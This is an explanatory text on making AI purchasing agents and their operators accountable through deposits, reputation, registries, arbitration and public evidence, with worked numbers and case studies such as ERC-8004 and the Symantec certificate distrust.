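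Reputation can have a strong effect even between strangers. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) mentions an eBay seller who botched a sale, then sent the buyer more than the purchase price and asked them not to post a negative comment. The buyer gained, but later customers never learned of the mistake. Other eBay users hesitated to post bad reviews because they feared getting one in return.

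Arbitration is useful across borders because the New York Convention of 1958 requires courts in more than 170 countries to enforce foreign awards, with limited exceptions. For high-value agreements, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that the parties name the arbitrators, the standard of evidence and the cancellation period in advance. It concedes that this process works only at human speed.

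### When cheating doesn't pay

Suppose the operator could add 3,000 euros of invented orders to its monthly statement and keep the money. If the firm proves it, the operator loses a deposit $D$ and the value $V$ of its established identity, meaning the extra profit it makes because customers know and trust it. With a gain $g$ and a probability of proof $p$, cheating doesn't pay on average if

$$g < p\,(D + V).$$

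If the firm compares the statement with the marketplaces' receipts in one month out of five, $p$ is 20%, and the operator must have more than 3,000 / 0.2 = 15,000 euros at stake. If it compares them in four months out of five, more than 3,750 euros is enough.

The deposit can be smaller if the identity is valuable. Suppose a trusted operator earns 500 euros a month more than a newcomer. The operator's identity is worth about 6,000 euros if rebuilding that trust under a new name would take a year, but only 500 if it would take a month.

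| Probability of proof | Total at stake must exceed | Deposit must exceed, if the identity is worth €6,000 | Deposit must exceed, if the identity is worth €500 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | €15,000 | €9,000 | €14,500 |
| 40% | €7,500 | €1,500 | €7,000 |
| 80% | €3,750 | No deposit needed | €3,250 |

Better evidence therefore saves honest operators money. If an operator borrows its deposit at 8% a year, a deposit of 15,000 euros costs it 1,200 euros a year and one of 3,750 euros costs 300. Helping the firm get receipts from both marketplaces would be worth up to 900 euros a year to the operator.

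$p$ is the probability that a false statement leads to a penalty. If the firm notices 80% of the false statements but the arbitrator accepts its evidence only half the time, $p$ is 40% and the amount at stake has to double. The deposit also has to cover everything the operator could take before anyone acts. An operator that cheats ten customers in the same month gains 30,000 euros, so even if $p$ is 80%, it needs more than 37,500 euros at stake, and a single deposit of 3,750 euros shared by all ten customers protects them badly.

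The gain from cheating and the value of the agent's identity also tend to grow together. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models reputation as capital that attracts business. A longer and better record brings an agent more orders, which gives it more to lose, but customers also entrust it with more money that it could take. The agent compares the profit from staying honest with what it could take immediately, after which it would restart from a worse position. Reputation deters cheating only if recovering from that position is slow or expensive.

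### New names for old offenders

Friedman and Resnick modelled cooperation among players who can take new names for free. In each round, players meet in random pairs and either cooperate or defect. Two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other player loses 1. No authority enforces good behaviour, but everyone can look up what each name has done.

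With permanent names, full cooperation is possible. Players cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who followed the rules in the last round, and defect against a known offender for one round. Defecting earns a player 1 point more today. In the next round, the offender has to accept a loss of 1 instead of a gain of 1, which costs 2 points. If a share $\alpha$ of players leaves after each round, the threat works as long as

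$$2(1-\alpha) \ge 1, \quad\text{or}\quad \alpha \le \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

If players can change names for free, an offender can come back as a newcomer and everyone cooperates with it again. Feldman and Chuang, in *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms*, call this whitewashing. In theory, players could deter offenders by threatening to stop all cooperation after a single offence by anyone, but then one malicious player or one accidental offence would end cooperation for everyone.

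The more robust solution is to treat newcomers badly until they have earned trust. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying dues" and prove that in a large group where mistakes sometimes happen and participants can freely change names, no stable arrangement can achieve much more cooperation. For the firm, it would mean giving unknown operators small orders on poor terms. Honest newcomers would get the same treatment.

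An entry fee lets newcomers be trusted from the start, but it keeps out honest operators who expect to earn less in the marketplace than the fee. Friedman and Resnick's other proposal is a certificate that gives each person one permanent pseudonym per community, which other members can't connect with the person's real name. This preserves privacy well, but someone has to make sure that nobody gets two certificates. For companies, this would also require checking who owns them, because one person can found several.

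PeerReview can prove that a particular key's owner broke the rules, but it can't recognise the same owner behind a new key. A computer caught cheating could therefore return under another name. Haeberlen and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that every computer has a key linked to a unique identity.

### What an open registry has shown

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes a standard for agents that deal with strangers. It defines three public registries on a blockchain. One gives agents identities, another collects feedback from customers, and the third records independent checks of an agent's work, for example by validators who put down a deposit and repeat the job. The standard leaves rewards and forfeitures to whichever validation system an agent uses.

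The identity and feedback registries went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected all the registries' entries on three blockchains up to 13 May.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback with no proof of payment or link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
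| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no feedback after removing those reviewers' records | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of pushing a score above 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose wallets got their first money from the same source. A shared source doesn't prove that one person controls the wallets, so some of these reviewers may be independent. Manipulation is cheap either way, because an owner whose wallet the registry blocks from rating their own agent can open another wallet and rate it from there.

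The registry's standard summary is an average, which makes false accusations easy. If an agent has $n$ ratings with an average of $m$, a single new rating of

$$x = (n+1)\tau - nm$$

moves the average to any target $\tau$. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would reduce its score to zero, and the registry would accept that number.

Capping ratings at 100 does little to stop false ratings from raising an agent's average. An agent with four ratings that average 85 needs only two false ratings of 100 to reach 90. Xiong and colleagues recommend using medians, requiring proof of a real transaction, and making it more expensive to influence a score when more money depends on it.

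They found no confirmed deployment of the third registry on the main networks. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) also reported that this registry was not yet meaningfully populated. Data up to May therefore provides plenty of evidence about cheap identities and ratings, but almost none about whether deposits deter bad work by agents.

Registration has continued to grow anyway. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) counts more than 550,000 agent identities in blockchain-based markets by October 2026. Its design limits the total that honest participants can lose to fake identities, without trying to work out which ones are fake.

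Each participant decides how much money it would risk on particular others, and each of these amounts sets the capacity of a link between the two. A payment can go through only along a chain of links with enough unused capacity. If honest participants have two links to an attacker's group, each worth 10 dollars, the group can put at most 20 dollars of their money at risk, whether it runs four identities or 10,000. A payment reserves capacity on every link it uses. A good or neutral rating then frees that capacity, and a bad one uses it up permanently.

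This lets malicious buyers destroy trust between honest participants by leaving bad ratings. Zhang and colleagues limit the damage by making attackers pay honest sellers before using links into the honest group. If chains have at most four links, an attacker who has paid 100 dollars can destroy at most 300 dollars of capacity between honest participants.

In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, losses stayed within the limit, and approving a common payment cost about 4 to 21 cents. The design still depends on somebody choosing a starting set of participants that everyone assumes to be honest.

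### Who decides that a deposit is lost

Some faults leave enough evidence to prove them. To help run Ethereum, a validator deposits at least 32 ether and takes turns proposing blocks of transactions. It must not sign two different blocks for the same turn. If it does, anyone can submit the two signatures to the network. The software checks that both come from the validator's key and apply to the same turn, which doesn't require anyone to judge what the validator intended. It then takes part of the deposit and removes the validator.

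The rule is clear but harsh. Some validators have lost money by mistakenly running the same key on a backup machine, and anyone who steals a key can cause the same penalty. The rule applies anyway because an honest validator never needs to sign two blocks for one turn and can take precautions against doing so.

A deposit agreement for the purchasing agent could cover a few faults of this type, such as the operator signing two different log roots for the same number of orders or using one order number for two different orders. A breach of the monthly limit is a little harder to prove, because even if the agent signed orders totalling 23,000 euros against a limit of 20,000, the firm may have cancelled one of them. The operator should therefore get a few days to produce a signed cancellation before it loses its deposit.

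*The Agent Economy* (2026) goes much further, claiming that agents can't be sued and that a program holding the money can be both "judge and the executioner". Its example is an agent that performs a computation and submits a cryptographic proof, which a program can check, but a program can't inspect a crate of pumps. The claim about lawsuits is also misleading, because the people and companies behind an agent can often be sued. Zhu and colleagues are more cautious and list outside verification, uncertain service quality and legal liability among the things a blockchain can't settle.

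Suppose the firm orders six pumps for 3,600 euros and says that only four arrived. The supplier has a signed delivery note for six. Each document may be genuine, and the supplier, the carrier or someone at the workshop may have made a mistake. Somebody has to examine the evidence and decide whom to believe.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes a procedure for disputes like this:

1. The party doing the work puts down a deposit before it starts.
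2. The customer has a fixed period to object. If it doesn't, the work counts as successful.
3. To object, the customer must put down a matching deposit.
4. If software can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who gets the money.
5. If an error comes to light after the period ends, the worker's reputation can still suffer.

The matching deposit discourages frivolous complaints, but it can also discourage honest ones. The two missing pumps are worth 1,200 euros. Suppose the firm has to put down 3,600 and forfeits it if it loses. With a panel that decides correctly 70% of the time, an honest complaint is worth on average

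$$0.7 \times 1{,}200 - 0.3 \times 3{,}600 = -240 \text{ euros},$$

so the firm does better to accept the loss. With a panel that is right 90% of the time, the complaint is worth 720 euros. A deposit based on the disputed amount would make more sense than one based on the whole order.

Like the third party in an exchange of signatures, the panel is a trusted party with a much narrower role than a central provider. It decides only one dispute, over money that both sides deposited in advance. A panel of AI agents isn't necessarily more neutral than a human one, because agents built on the same model may make the same mistake.

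### How browsers punish certificate authorities

The market for website certificates has the best record of turning public evidence into penalties. A certificate authority loses its business if the main browsers stop accepting its certificates.

After the attack on DigiNotar in 2011, browser makers stopped trusting its certificates and the company went bankrupt within weeks. Public certificate logs didn't exist yet. The fraud came to light when a user in Iran got a warning from Chrome, which had a built-in list of the keys that Google's own sites could use. Most websites had no such protection.

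The logs helped expose improper certificates from a much larger company, Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities. In September 2015, Google found a log entry for a google.com certificate that it had never requested. A Symantec brand had created it during internal tests. Google required Symantec to log all new certificates from June 2016. In January 2017, an independent researcher, Andrew Ayer, found more improper certificates in the logs.

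Google said at least 30,000 certificates had been issued without proper oversight, while Symantec admitted to 127. Reading the logs alone couldn't settle the dispute, because a certificate doesn't show how carefully an authority checked the applicant. But Google could act without Symantec's agreement, and Chrome stopped accepting Symantec's older certificates in April 2018 and the rest in October. By then, Symantec had sold the business to DigiCert.

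Logs can also make a penalty more precise. In 2024, Google decided to stop trusting new certificates from Entrust after years of compliance failures. Chrome continued to accept certificates logged by 11 November 2024, so websites could replace them when they expired. Because the cutoff depended on when each certificate was logged, Entrust couldn't get around it by backdating certificates.

Anyone could read the evidence against Symantec, but only a few browser makers could use it to block the company's certificates. A website owner who finds a false certificate can complain, but can't make other people's browsers reject it. The market for agents has no equivalent of a browser. The closest candidates are payment companies and very large marketplaces, and they would need a reason to act on a stranger's evidence.

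### When word doesn't reach the right people

Without such powerful parties, customers have to punish an operator themselves. That works only if the people who deal with it next hear what it did. *Accountability in Dynamic Networks* (Vilaça and Rodrigues, 2016) studies this problem for computers that exchange messages with changing neighbours. Each computer benefits from receiving messages but uses up resources by sending them, and it gets information about others only from its neighbours.

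They prove that mutual punishment can't sustain cooperation unless the network allows "timely punishments". Suppose operator $i$ cheats customer $j$ in round $m$. There must be some third party $l$ who meets $i$ in a later round $m'$, with

$$m < m' < m + \rho,$$

and whom $j$'s warning can reach in time without passing through $i$. The limit $\rho$ has to hold for every possible victim. The third party can also be $j$ itself, if it meets $i$ again.

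If no such meeting occurs, the operator can cheat $j$ and behave perfectly towards everyone else. If the meeting can come arbitrarily late, the threat becomes too weak. Suppose the operator values each month's profit 10% less than the month before. Even if punishment is certain, losing 6,000 euros deters a gain of 3,000 only if the loss comes within six months, since

$$6{,}000 \times 0.9^6 \approx 3{,}189 \quad\text{but}\quad 6{,}000 \times 0.9^7 \approx 2{,}870.$$

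Vilaça and Rodrigues give file-sharing networks as an example where the condition can fail. People with similar tastes often exchange files with each other but rarely interact with anyone else, so someone cheated by a member of another group may never be able to warn the rest of that group. Similarly, an operator that mainly serves workshops in Spain could cheat a single customer in Finland. A public log would let that customer warn the customers in Spain, provided they check it before signing a contract.

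Timely warnings are enough when the exchanges are worth far more than the resources they use, as when computers share small but valuable secrets. Otherwise, those who could punish an offence also need enough information to coordinate. If ten customers each impose the full penalty for one missed message, the total punishment is out of proportion to the offence. Vilaça and Rodrigues show that cooperation is still possible in networks that always stay connected, if each computer knows how many neighbours its neighbours have.

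### Who pays for mistakes

Punishment based on opinions is easy to abuse. Haeberlen and colleagues point out that in reputation systems such as EigenTrust, a group of faulty computers can denounce an honest one. These systems also tend to detect only repeated offences. PeerReview avoids both problems because it can detect a single offence and requires proof that anyone can verify.

Statistical evidence calls for more caution. In a market with 1,000 honest operators, a test that wrongly flags 1% of them each month produces about ten false accusations a month. A statistical flag should lead to a closer look and perhaps a temporary hold on payments, but the deposit should stay untouched until the operator has had a chance to answer.

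True findings can cause harm too, if the people who act on them are competitors. The companies that own the joint marketplace could add rivals to a shared blacklist for minor breaches and forgive their own subsidiaries for serious ones. An agreement among competitors not to deal with someone may also break competition law. It is safer to publish the evidence and let each company decide for itself. The marketplace should log its penalties and the breaches it chose not to punish so that outsiders can compare them. Google faces a version of this conflict because it runs a certificate authority as well as Chrome.

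Large companies are often excluded more gradually because many others depend on them. Chrome phased out Symantec's certificates over many months because so many websites used them, while DigiNotar collapsed almost at once. DigiNotar's case was also more urgent, because attackers were already using its certificates.

Deposits have a similar effect. A deposit of 15,000 euros is minor for a large operator but could keep a two-person company out of the market. Gatta and colleagues warn that a higher stake raises the cost of both honest work and cheating, and can change how much effort an honest agent puts in. One remedy is to tie the deposit to the money at risk. If a new operator can have at most 1,000 euros of customers' money outstanding, and the chance of proof is 80%, a deposit just above 1,250 euros is enough. The operator still pays a form of dues, because it must turn down larger orders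 until it can afford a larger deposit.
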